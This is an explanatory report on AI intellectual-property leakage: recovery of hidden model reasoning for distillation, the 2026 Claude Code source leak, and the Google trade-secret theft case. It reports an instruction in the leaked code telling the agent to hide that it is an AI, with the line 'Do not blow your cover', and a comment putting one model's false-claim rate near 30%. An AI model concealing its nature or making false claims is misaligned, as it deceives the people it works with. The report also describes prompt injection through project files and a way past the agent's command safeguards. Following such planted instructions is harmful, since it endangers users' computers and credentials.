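Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows API users only optional summaries of this reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. The full text includes abandoned approaches and corrections, so a student model trained on it can learn how the teacher model reached an answer.

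In October 2026, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in how OpenAI's service shortened long conversations. The flaw had let Xint recover the AI's full reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint had found it in August. OpenAI confirmed it, deployed a fix on 23 October, three days before Xint published its research, and paid a $6,000 reward.

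Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw could have made it cheaper to distill a competitor's model. This is plausible because a developer with richer examples may need fewer of them. But Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so it did not measure any saving.

OpenAI has tested something close to this. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only from what users normally see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After a further round of training, it was ahead only when both students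 could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less.

OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. Its results seem to support a weaker claim, that access to the hidden reasoning helps a student model in some conditions. The student trained only on ordinary answers and summaries also learned a good deal, and a developer cannot hide those from its customers.

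The same kind of weakness had affected other companies. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Indian Express reported in *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* The three companies then changed their services. The researchers also gave several open-weight models the first few words of the recovered reasoning and let them continue. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while a DeepSeek model's did not resemble Claude's. This is some of the best independent evidence against Moonshot, but the researchers wrote that it "cannot causally establish distillation".

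OpenAI says its defences have improved since. In its automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut the data lost to distillation by 90% to 99%. Both companies were measuring their own work, and neither figure includes attempts they failed to detect or think of.

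### Access, imitation and possession

The Discord group had temporary use of a model, a distiller gets a partial imitation of one, and a thief who copies the weights has the model itself. The table compares what each can do.

| | Temporary use | Distilled imitation | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider has | Answers, while access lasts | A different model trained on saved answers | The original model |
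| Abilities | Whatever the developer's service offers | Some of the original's, mainly in the areas the outsider asked about | All of the original's |
| What else the outsider needs | Very little | A model to start from, computing power and skilled staff | Hardware to run the model |
| Safeguards | The developer's remain in place | Only those the outsider adds | The outsider can remove them |
| What the developer can observe | All use, if it looks | The collection of answers, but not what the student does later | Nothing |
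| What the developer can stop | All further use | Further collection only | Nothing |

A distilled model may be as permanent as a stolen one. Once the student model exists, its makers can run or publish it even if the teacher model's developer closes their accounts. But distillation takes far more work than copying a file, and the result is probably worse.

It is hard to say how much worse. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports the three agencies' claim that distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones and cut the cost of research and computing. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that it helps make China "an even faster follower". The short lag between the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones reflects everything their developers did, not just distillation. People in the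 Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also contributed.

To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. OpenAI's experiment doesn't separate the causes either, because both student models were trained on the teacher model's output and differed only in how much of its reasoning was included.

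DeepSeek launched an updated model on 17 October 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If The Information's sources are right that the update benefited from Astra's answers, the timing suggests that a competitor can put a new model's abilities to use within weeks, though it doesn't show how many of those abilities the competitor captured.

A student might also be dangerous without coming close to its teacher overall. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that also work for attacks. CNAS worries about what state hackers could do with Chinese models that match Mythos's cyber abilities. A developer that mainly wanted those abilities could focus its questions on them and accept a student that was mediocre at everything else.

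## Leaked agent code: Claude Code in March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code public, days after leaving nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible. Claude Code gathers the files a task needs, sends them to Claude, and carries out the edits and commands in Claude's replies. Nolan pointed out in her report on the leak that at least some of the product's abilities come from this software rather than the model.

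### How one file exposed the code

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a language that programmers convert into JavaScript before running it. Before a release, a build tool usually joins the source files, removes the comments and shortens the names, so "userPermission" may become "a". The result, called minified code, works the same but is tedious to read. A source map is a separate file that matches each piece of minified code with the original line. Programmers use it to find the line that caused a crash, and they normally leave it out when they release a closed-source product.

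Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8 MB source map. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to an archive of the original files on Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes the map as containing the code itself. A source map can work either way, and both give outsiders the readable code.

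Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, produces source maps unless programmers switch this off. InfoQ noted that one line in the package's settings would have kept the map out of the package. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, blamed the release process, saying that it has "a few manual steps" and that the team got one of them wrong (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this.

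An early version of Claude Code exposed its source in much the same way in February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) counts the 2026 leak as the second, while InfoQ mentions reports that it was the third. More than a year after the first leak, Anthropic was still relying on people to perform a manual step correctly.

### From release to rewrite

Accounts differ on when Anthropic released version 2.1.88. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 30 March, and most others give 31 March. Both could be right, since late evening in California is already the next day in Europe. VentureBeat (2026) puts the first public post at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, wrote the post and included a download link. The social network X had counted more than 21 million views of one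 such post by the time The Indian Express published *Anthropic blunder exposes 2,000 lines of Claude Code’s internal source code*.

That headline confuses lines with files, so it is wrong by a factor of about 250. The article gives nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. The security company Zscaler (2026) counted 1,906 files and about 513,000 lines, and Adversa AI, another security company, reported more than 519,000 lines. The line counts differ by little more than 1%, probably because the sources counted different things.

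Within hours, people had copied the files to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the package and skipped version 2.1.88 in its list of releases. Late that Tuesday, it sent GitHub a takedown notice, a formal demand under American copyright law to remove the copies.

Estimates of how many copies existed vary much more than the line counts. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, which are personal copies of a repository that stay linked to the original. The Czech site Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* gives 41,500, and Zscaler found repositories with as many as 82,000. But the network of forks that GitHub disabled contained only about 8,100 repositories. These figures probably describe different repositories at different times. Some may include a rewritten version of Claude Code called Claw-Code, which people copied even more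 than the original.

The developer Sigrid Jin made Claw-Code overnight by having Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rewrite the main parts of Claude Code in Python. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) writes that Jin acted because programmers expected Anthropic to take action against the copies. In *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, Shrivastava writes that Jin responded after the takedowns began. Neither order of events is certain. The popular story that Jin woke at 4 a.m. and finished before sunrise seems to come from Jin. PiunikaWeb also lists OpenCode among the rewrites, but that open-source tool existed before the leak.

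### What the files contained

The code showed in detail how Claude Code selects its actions. InfoQ describes about 40 tools, for tasks such as reading files or running commands, each with its own permission check. Another 46,000 lines handle communication with the model. The files also included system prompts and, by VentureBeat's count, more than 2,500 lines that check commands before Claude Code runs them.

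Programmers were especially interested in how Claude Code remembers a long project. *Inside Claude Code* explains that the model's context always includes a short index of where to find notes on each topic. Claude Code opens a note only when it needs one, and it searches the full record of past sessions without loading it, which leaves more room for the current task. VentureBeat adds that the model has instructions to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code. VentureBeat relied partly on an analysis a user posted on X, though anyone with the files could check it.

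Zscaler also counted 44 feature flags (switches that turn a function on or off) in the files, more than 20 of them for features that Anthropic had not released. One feature, Kairos, would keep Claude Code working in the background and let it tidy its memory while the user was away. Another, Ultraplan, would send large planning jobs to Anthropic's servers. A third, Buddy, was a virtual pet, apparently meant for April Fools' Day.

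Some comments in the code concerned Anthropic's models. According to VentureBeat, one comment put the rate of false claims at 29% to 30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for the fourth. VentureBeat took Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6, but Nolan had seen a draft announcement in which Anthropic used the name for a new class of model, larger than any it was selling. Readers of the code therefore couldn't be certain which model the error rate described.

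The "undercover" mode attracted the most criticism. Its instructions told Claude Code not to mention internal codenames, unreleased versions or the fact that it was an AI when contributing to public software projects, and included the line "Do not blow your cover." *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to test unannounced models without revealing them. That is a reasonable motive for hiding codenames, but it doesn't explain hiding AI authorship from the projects' maintainers.

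Programmers who read the files also described a defence against distillation. Claude Code could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to its requests, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would collect false examples. These accounts come from blogs and forum posts, and Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed them. If they are accurate, the leak undermined the defence, because anyone who knows about the fake tools can filter them out.

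### What the files did not contain

The archive contained no weights or credentials and, according to Anthropic, no customer data. Zscaler also said the leak had not exposed weights or user data. None of the published descriptions mentions training code. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium called the files an operational blueprint of the current version and warned against equating them with weights or training data.

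Some writers confused the tool's code with the model. Analytics Insight (2026) described the leak as exposing the "entire source code for Claude AI, which is their AI model". Nakamura (2026), in *Anthropic's Accidental GitHub Takedown Exposes Code Leak Crisis*, wrote of "leaked Claude model code" and said that someone had leaked it to GitHub, which leaves out Anthropic's own mistake. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic uses the name Claude for both the model and the tool, and the tool's full source code did leak.

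### What competitors gained

VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and said rivals could now build similar agents for a fraction of the cost. It put the product's annual sales at $2.5 billion. Axios said the leak would not sink Anthropic but would give every competitor a free engineering education.

The main argument against such claims is that Anthropic had already given the program to every user. An unnamed commenter quoted by InfoQ said it contained the system prompts in plain text and the rest of the code in minified form. Outsiders had already worked out parts of the code, and Anthropic had sent a takedown notice over one such effort. OpenAI and Google had also published the code of their command-line programming tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in 2025, so a competitor could legally study how others built an agent.

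This argument is strong against the idea that the leak gave away a secret formula, but the leak still changed something. InfoQ points out that the original names, comments and file structure make the code much easier to understand. A comment can explain why an engineer chose one method and abandoned another, and nobody can recover that explanation from minified code. This partly supports RAND's view that harnesses are worth protecting.

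Evidence that a competitor used anything from the leak is hard to find. No company would advertise that it had, and two teams may arrive at the same memory design independently. Claw-Code shows that outsiders could quickly make something similar. Jenkins reports that 100,000 people had bookmarked it, though bookmarks are a better measure of curiosity than of use. When American agencies accused MiniMax in September of exploiting Claude Code, they objected to its use of the working product, which ran on Claude.

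Axios considered the product plans the newest part of the loss, because competitors could see that Anthropic was working on longer autonomous tasks, better memory and cooperation between agents. Much of this was probably easy to guess. Plans also lose their value once the company carries them out. Anthropic had already released one feature on Axios' list, phone control of Claude Code, and it announced Mythos a week after the leak, so competitors gained very little time by learning about these from the files.

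### The search for vulnerabilities

Readable code makes it easier to look for flaws, and a flaw in Claude Code can be serious because the program runs commands on the user's computer. An attacker may hide instructions in a software project and wait for someone to open it with Claude Code. Using the leaked files, the attacker could try to word those instructions to get past the safeguards the files describe.

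The clearest case of researchers finding flaws through the leak is *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026), in which the security company Phoenix Security says the leak led it to three flaws that could let an attacker run commands and steal credentials. The company began studying the code on the evening of 31 March and reported the first flaw to Anthropic at 21:13 UTC that day. Less than eight hours later, Anthropic replied that the program was working as designed and compared the feature to a similar one in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Phoenix Security disagreed and said it could still exploit all three flaws in version 2.1.91 on 3 April.

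All three findings have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but a number doesn't prove that a finding is a flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), the American standards agency's entry for one of them, links to Phoenix Security's report and carries a notice that the agency does not necessarily agree with the pages it links to. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), in another database, is tagged "disputed". The leak led researchers to these findings, but it is still unresolved whether they describe flaws or intended features that users must handle carefully.

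Adversa AI found a different problem within days of the leak. In some circumstances, Claude Code stopped applying the rules users had set to block certain commands. SecurityWeek called this a genuine and critical vulnerability. It does not say whether Adversa worked from the leaked files, but Adversa probably did, because it quoted a comment from the code and minification normally removes comments. According to Claw Times (2026), a little-known news site, Anthropic fixed the problem on 6 April, and its code had contained a solution for months.

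Researchers had also found serious flaws in Claude Code before the leak, and Zscaler lists two with CVE numbers. It argues that the leak made them easier to exploit against anyone who had not updated. Investigators do not appear to have traced any attack to a flaw found in the leaked code. The known effect so far is that researchers worked faster, and at least one of their findings seems to have made Claude Code safer.

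On the same day as the leak, 31 March, attackers had harmful versions of axios, a software library that Claude Code uses, on npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm in those three hours may have received a program that gave the attackers control of their computer. That period ended almost five hours before Shou's post, and both InfoQ and VentureBeat treat the attack as separate from the leak.

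### Fake copies for curious programmers

The best-documented harm came from people who used news of the leak to spread malware. Zscaler found a GitHub repository advertised as the leaked code with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code". Visitors who ran the program inside installed Vidar, which steals information, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

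The criminals did not need the leaked code for this. Trend Micro (2026), another security company, found that they had been running the same operation since February, imitating more than 25 software brands, and that they switched to imitating Claude Code within 24 hours of the leak. Without the leak, they would presumably have used another brand. But a programmer looking for leaked code expects to find it in a stranger's repository, so the usual advice to download only from the official source doesn't help much.

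*Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* reports at least 533 downloads of the latest version of the harmful file. Some people will have downloaded it without running it, and security researchers will have downloaded it to study it, so this figure is not the number of victims. Downloads of earlier versions would add to the total.

### Takedowns and rewrites

Anthropic's takedown notice initially removed too much, but in the end it removed too little. Under GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, a copyright owner has to identify each fork it wants removed. However, PiunikaWeb explains that GitHub may disable a network of more than 100 repositories if the owner states that most of the forks infringe as much as the original. Anthropic's notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, but it also included such a statement. Anthropic (2025) had used similar wording in a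 notice after the earlier leak.

GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that many contained no leaked code and were forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for bug reports. It describes a single notice that GitHub applied to the whole network of repositories, while Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describe 8,100 notices.

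Cherny said that the sweep was "not intentional", and a colleague called it "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that Anthropic then limited its request to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the rest. According to Jenkins, GitHub received 2,661 notices in all of 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories. This one notice briefly affected about a sixth as many repositories.

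The smaller request could not remove the code from circulation. Zscaler still found it in hundreds of public repositories after Anthropic sent takedown notices. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, reports that people had also stored copies on decentralised platforms that do not respond to such notices. Notices to websites cannot remove copies saved on people's own computers.

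Claw-Code presents a harder legal problem. Copyright protects how code is written but not the idea behind it, so companies have long rewritten competitors' software with two separate teams, one that studies the original and describes what it does and another that writes new code from the description. Jin had Codex do the rewriting. Jenkins doubts that this provides the same separation and thinks Claw-Code may legally count as an adaptation of Claude Code. According to the project, independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in Claw-Code, but no court has tested that claim.

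Anthropic's own rights are also uncertain. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and American copyright law does not protect work that an AI produced without enough human creativity. To win, Anthropic might have to show how much its engineers contributed. A commenter on Slashdot (2026) argued that if Anthropic claimed an AI's rewrite is still a copy, others could say the same about what Claude learned from their work. The comparison is loose, since training on many works differs from rewriting one, but it may give Anthropic a reason to avoid the case. Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April.

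### What a software update can fix

Leaked agent code is dangerous mainly because it shows attackers how other people's installations work. When Anthropic changes the permission checks and users install the new version, an attacker who studied version 2.1.88 has partly outdated information. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.91 by 3 April, three days after the leak. Updates don't offer the same protection when weights leak, because whoever has the weights can do harm with the old model itself. Updates also don't affect people who keep running a leaked copy of Claude Code, and competitors can still use any good design ideas they found in it.

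Cherny said his team had made a couple of improvements to the release process and was adding automatic checks. These changes should make a similar leak less likely, though Anthropic does not appear to have published the details.

Anthropic also began marking some of Claude Code's traffic in April. According to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026), the program put invisible characters into requests from users who connected through certain Chinese intermediaries or competing AI labs. Given the timing, Anthropic may have wanted to replace the decoys that the leak had exposed. Anthropic did not mention the markers in its release notes, but by 1 July a researcher had found them in the publicly available version.

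## Training code and research methods: the Google trade-secret case

The Claude Code files showed how Anthropic built a product around its model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about an earlier stage, the chips and software Google uses to train its models. He began in May 2022, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. This is probably the best-documented theft of AI know-how, because prosecutors had to explain in court what he took and how he got it out.

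### What the files described

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Google buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company and designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Ding's duties included software for the GPUs, but he had access to confidential information about both kinds of chip and about the models that ran on them.

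The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs: the chip's internal specifications, the design of the machines and larger systems Google builds from it, and the software that lets the chips communicate and divides them among jobs. Two more cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover a custom network card and its software, which move data quickly between machines.

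The original charges, in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), were more specific, naming TPU versions 4 and 6 and the cluster management system, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Prosecutors called this program the "brain" of Google's data centres. Without a good one, a company wastes much of the computing power it has paid for, because chips stand idle while they wait for work or for data from other chips.

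Neither indictment lists weights, training data or the code for training a particular model among the stolen material. Much of it was design documents, which describe software but don't necessarily include its code. RAND's term "algorithmic insight" therefore fits Ding's files better than "training code".

Prosecutors first said he took more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Only some of these contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts that part at more than 2,000 pages, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts it at 105. The 105 may be a count of documents, which would then average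 about 20 pages each.

At 3 KB of text per page, the 14,000 pages come to about 42 MB, less than the single file that exposed Claude Code. Diagrams would add to that, but the total would still be far smaller than the weights of a large model.

### How the copying went unnoticed

Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He then saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

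According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this method got the files past the data loss prevention system. Prosecutors did not explain why it worked. Perhaps the system could recognise the original documents but not a new PDF with the same text. An upload from Google's network to a Google service may also have looked ordinary.

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, when he added more to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave the company. On 8 December, he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the files in the first account, and later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

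Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan, a start-up he had founded. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last.

Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies this person as an intern. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he planned to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

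Google evidently had a record of the uploads for most of that time, but nobody seems to have looked at it until the news from Beijing prompted them to. Even on 8 December, when investigators knew that Ding had moved files to a personal account, they apparently took his word that there was nothing else. Limits on outgoing data, which can slow the theft of weights, would hardly have affected him, because a few dozen megabytes pass unnoticed in a normal day's work. Login checks couldn't have stopped him either, since he had permission to read what he copied.

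### Theft, espionage and the question of when

American law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Prosecutors therefore described Google's guards and badge readers in detail and said that only staff whose jobs required it could see the secrets. Ding's lawyers replied that a great many employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but a lab that lets most of its staff read most of its code may still weaken both its security and its case in court.

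Prosecutors charged Ding with two crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, for each of the seven categories. To prove theft of trade secrets, they had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that the theft would harm Google. Each count of that crime carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one.

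Before the trial, Ding argued that the espionage law applied only if a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, Courthouse News reported. The jury then found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

On 20 August 2026, Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions and let the seven for theft stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His reason was narrower than the one in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which explains that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and hoped to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom chips. But the evidence of these plans came from late 2023, and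 the theft that prosecutors described to the jury ended in April of that year. Chhabria said he could not infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files again in December 2023, when he did have such plans. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. The espionage case therefore failed because of when Ding formed his plans, and a future prosecutor with the same evidence might charge the later download separately.

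On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000.

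The judge seems to have been unsure how serious a thief Ding was. In the ruling that overturned the espionage convictions, he used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, at sentencing, he described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding may have copied the material systematically but been very bad at using it.

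The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets. That accusation does not require intent to help the Chinese state, so the department did not need the convictions that Chhabria had overturned.

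The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. But according to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

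### Closer to training code: xAI and OpenAI

Two later cases may have involved the code and methods for training models, but the public knows much less about them. In August 2025, xAI, the company that developed Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a civil case, and they do not establish that any file reached OpenAI. xAI did not name OpenAI as a defendant in that suit.

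A court can order someone in Li's position to return files and can temporarily restrict his work, but it can't make him forget what he knows. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer who copies nothing may still take the most useful ideas to the next employer, often lawfully, and it can be very hard to prove which knowledge is a trade secret and which is general skill.

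The OpenAI case began with a flaw in the company's user forum. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, describes how three researchers from the start-up Hacktron AI got in by uploading a malicious image. The forum software still contained an old version of an image-processing program, with a bug that the program's developers had fixed about a year earlier. Claude helped the researchers write the attack.

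Once inside, they found a mistake in the login system that OpenAI's employees used for both the forum and internal systems. They reported it to OpenAI about three hours after breaking into the forum, then took over an employee's account to see how far the problem went, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report. Deutscher dates these events to 23 and 24 June 2026 but says Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the second day. It came out on 24 July, so the month is probably wrong.

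There is little public evidence about what the repository held. Unnamed sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that it contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". An ordinary employee's account would probably have given access to OpenAI's large shared repository, including at least some research code. But Deutscher does not say whether this account also gave access to the restricted repositories for sensitive projects. The researchers may well have had access to some training code, though nobody has published a list of files that would confirm it. Deutscher also does not suggest that they kept copies.

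They reported the problem, as a company would hope, but anyone else who knew about the old bug could have tried the same thing during the previous year without reporting it.

### What stolen methods give their holder

Ding's files contained no model, only designs that anyone using them would have to adapt to their own chips. In its documents, Zhisuan made this sound easy, writing of Google's 10,000-chip platform, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." Neither indictment alleges that Zhisuan built such a system, and Ding's lawyers said there was no evidence that he had used the files commercially.

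Some of the files would have been more useful to a start-up than others. The TPU specifications describe a chip Google made for itself, so a competitor would have to design and manufacture its own version, which takes years and a great deal of money. The GPU documents concern chips that other companies can buy where export rules allow. A company that already had thousands of them could try to copy Google's way of connecting them and keeping them in use.

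Better cluster management helps a company with every model it trains on the cluster. If 10,000 chips spend 40% of their time on useful calculations and better management raises this to 50%, the company can do 25% more training with the same chips, which is equivalent to adding 2,500 chips at the old rate.

Training code would offer more direct help. It can show which data a lab used and in what proportions, when it changed the settings during a run, and how it scored the model's answers in reinforcement learning. Notes on failed experiments can be just as useful, since they can help a competitor avoid repeating them. The code would still need a lot of adapting to run elsewhere, because a lab writes it for its own chips, storage and internal tools.

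A software update can limit the harm from leaked agent code, but not from leaked training methods. A developer can change its own methods after a leak, but the old ones will work just as well for whoever has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some insights might also make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. Someone who trains a new model with stolen methods can leave out safety training from the start instead of having to remove safeguards later. The original developer would probably never see the model and might not know that its methods had been used.

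The Google files also show how a stolen method goes out of date. Ding finished his main series of uploads in May 2023. Google announced its sixth-generation TPU in May 2024, so he had confidential information about it at least a year before competitors could read the public description. Google announced the next generation in April 2025, and someone who had started copying the sixth-generation chip in 2023 would have been unlikely to finish by then. Know-how about running thousands of chips together probably lasts longer, because much of it applies to the next chip too.

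### Which should a lab protect first?

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs urgently needed to protect their methods. He thought China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the training methods behind them, whereas the labs were already developing the methods for much more powerful systems. He expected weights to become decisive once a model could do AI research itself. A country that was far behind could then steal the model and have it make the next discoveries.

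His ranking therefore depends on the date. Even in 2024, he did not think labs could delay securing weights, because he believed that protecting them against a capable state would take years of preparation, including new hardware and differently designed data centres.

Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs' secrets could be worth as much to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. RAND's later report was more cautious about numbers, but it also ranked some insights as more valuable than any single model.

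The main objection is that ideas spread anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and often reach the same result independently, which trade-secret law allows. Brundage's argument for putting weights first rests partly on this. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published a description of its training. American agencies accuse DeepSeek of using answers from OpenAI's models, so its discovery was perhaps not purely independent, but once the description was public, others could learn the method without OpenAI's code.

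Aschenbrenner disagreed that secrecy is hopeless. He pointed to trading firms, whose staff could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. He also thought that only a few dozen people at a lab needed the full details of any one breakthrough, even though thousands had access to them. The comparison with trading firms is good up to a point, but AI labs in California generally can't make departing employees wait before joining a competitor. Trading firms can often impose a wait of a year or more, by which time a strategy may be worthless.

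Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and he predicted that crucial secrets would leak within one to two years. Events since 2024 have not settled whether he was right. The best downloadable models are still only several months behind. Undetected theft would explain this, but so would distillation, published research and good engineers working on the same problems. Ding's case proves that insiders steal methods, but it gives little reason to think that his files helped anyone catch up.

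### Six months of methods against one set of weights

A rough calculation helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a competing lab has its own chips and staff and normally spends $100 million on computing to train a model. It steals every useful method the leading lab has found in the past six months and applies them all at once. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate RAND reported for 2012 to 2023, six months of progress multiplies the effect of computing power by the square root of three, or about 1.7.

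The competitor can then get the results of a $100 million training run for about $58 million. If progress has since sped up to sixfold a year, which is an assumption, the multiplier is about 2.4 and the cost falls to $41 million. Stealing a finished model that had cost $100 million to train would save the competitor the whole amount, but only once.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Multiplier for six months of methods | Cost of matching a $100 million run | Saving per run | Runs needed to save more than $100 million |
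|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.7 | $58 million | $42 million | 3 |
| Sixfold | 2.4 | $41 million | $59 million | 2 |

Stolen weights and stolen methods both lose value over time. If open-weight models catch up in four months, a competitor that steals weights gains four months with one model, after which it could download an equally good one for free. Stolen methods give an advantage until the competitor would have found or read about them anyway. If that takes about six months, the competitor may finish only one or two large runs first, and at the threefold rate it would save less than by stealing the model. If the methods stay secret for two years, it could use them in many more runs and would gain far more from them than from the weights.

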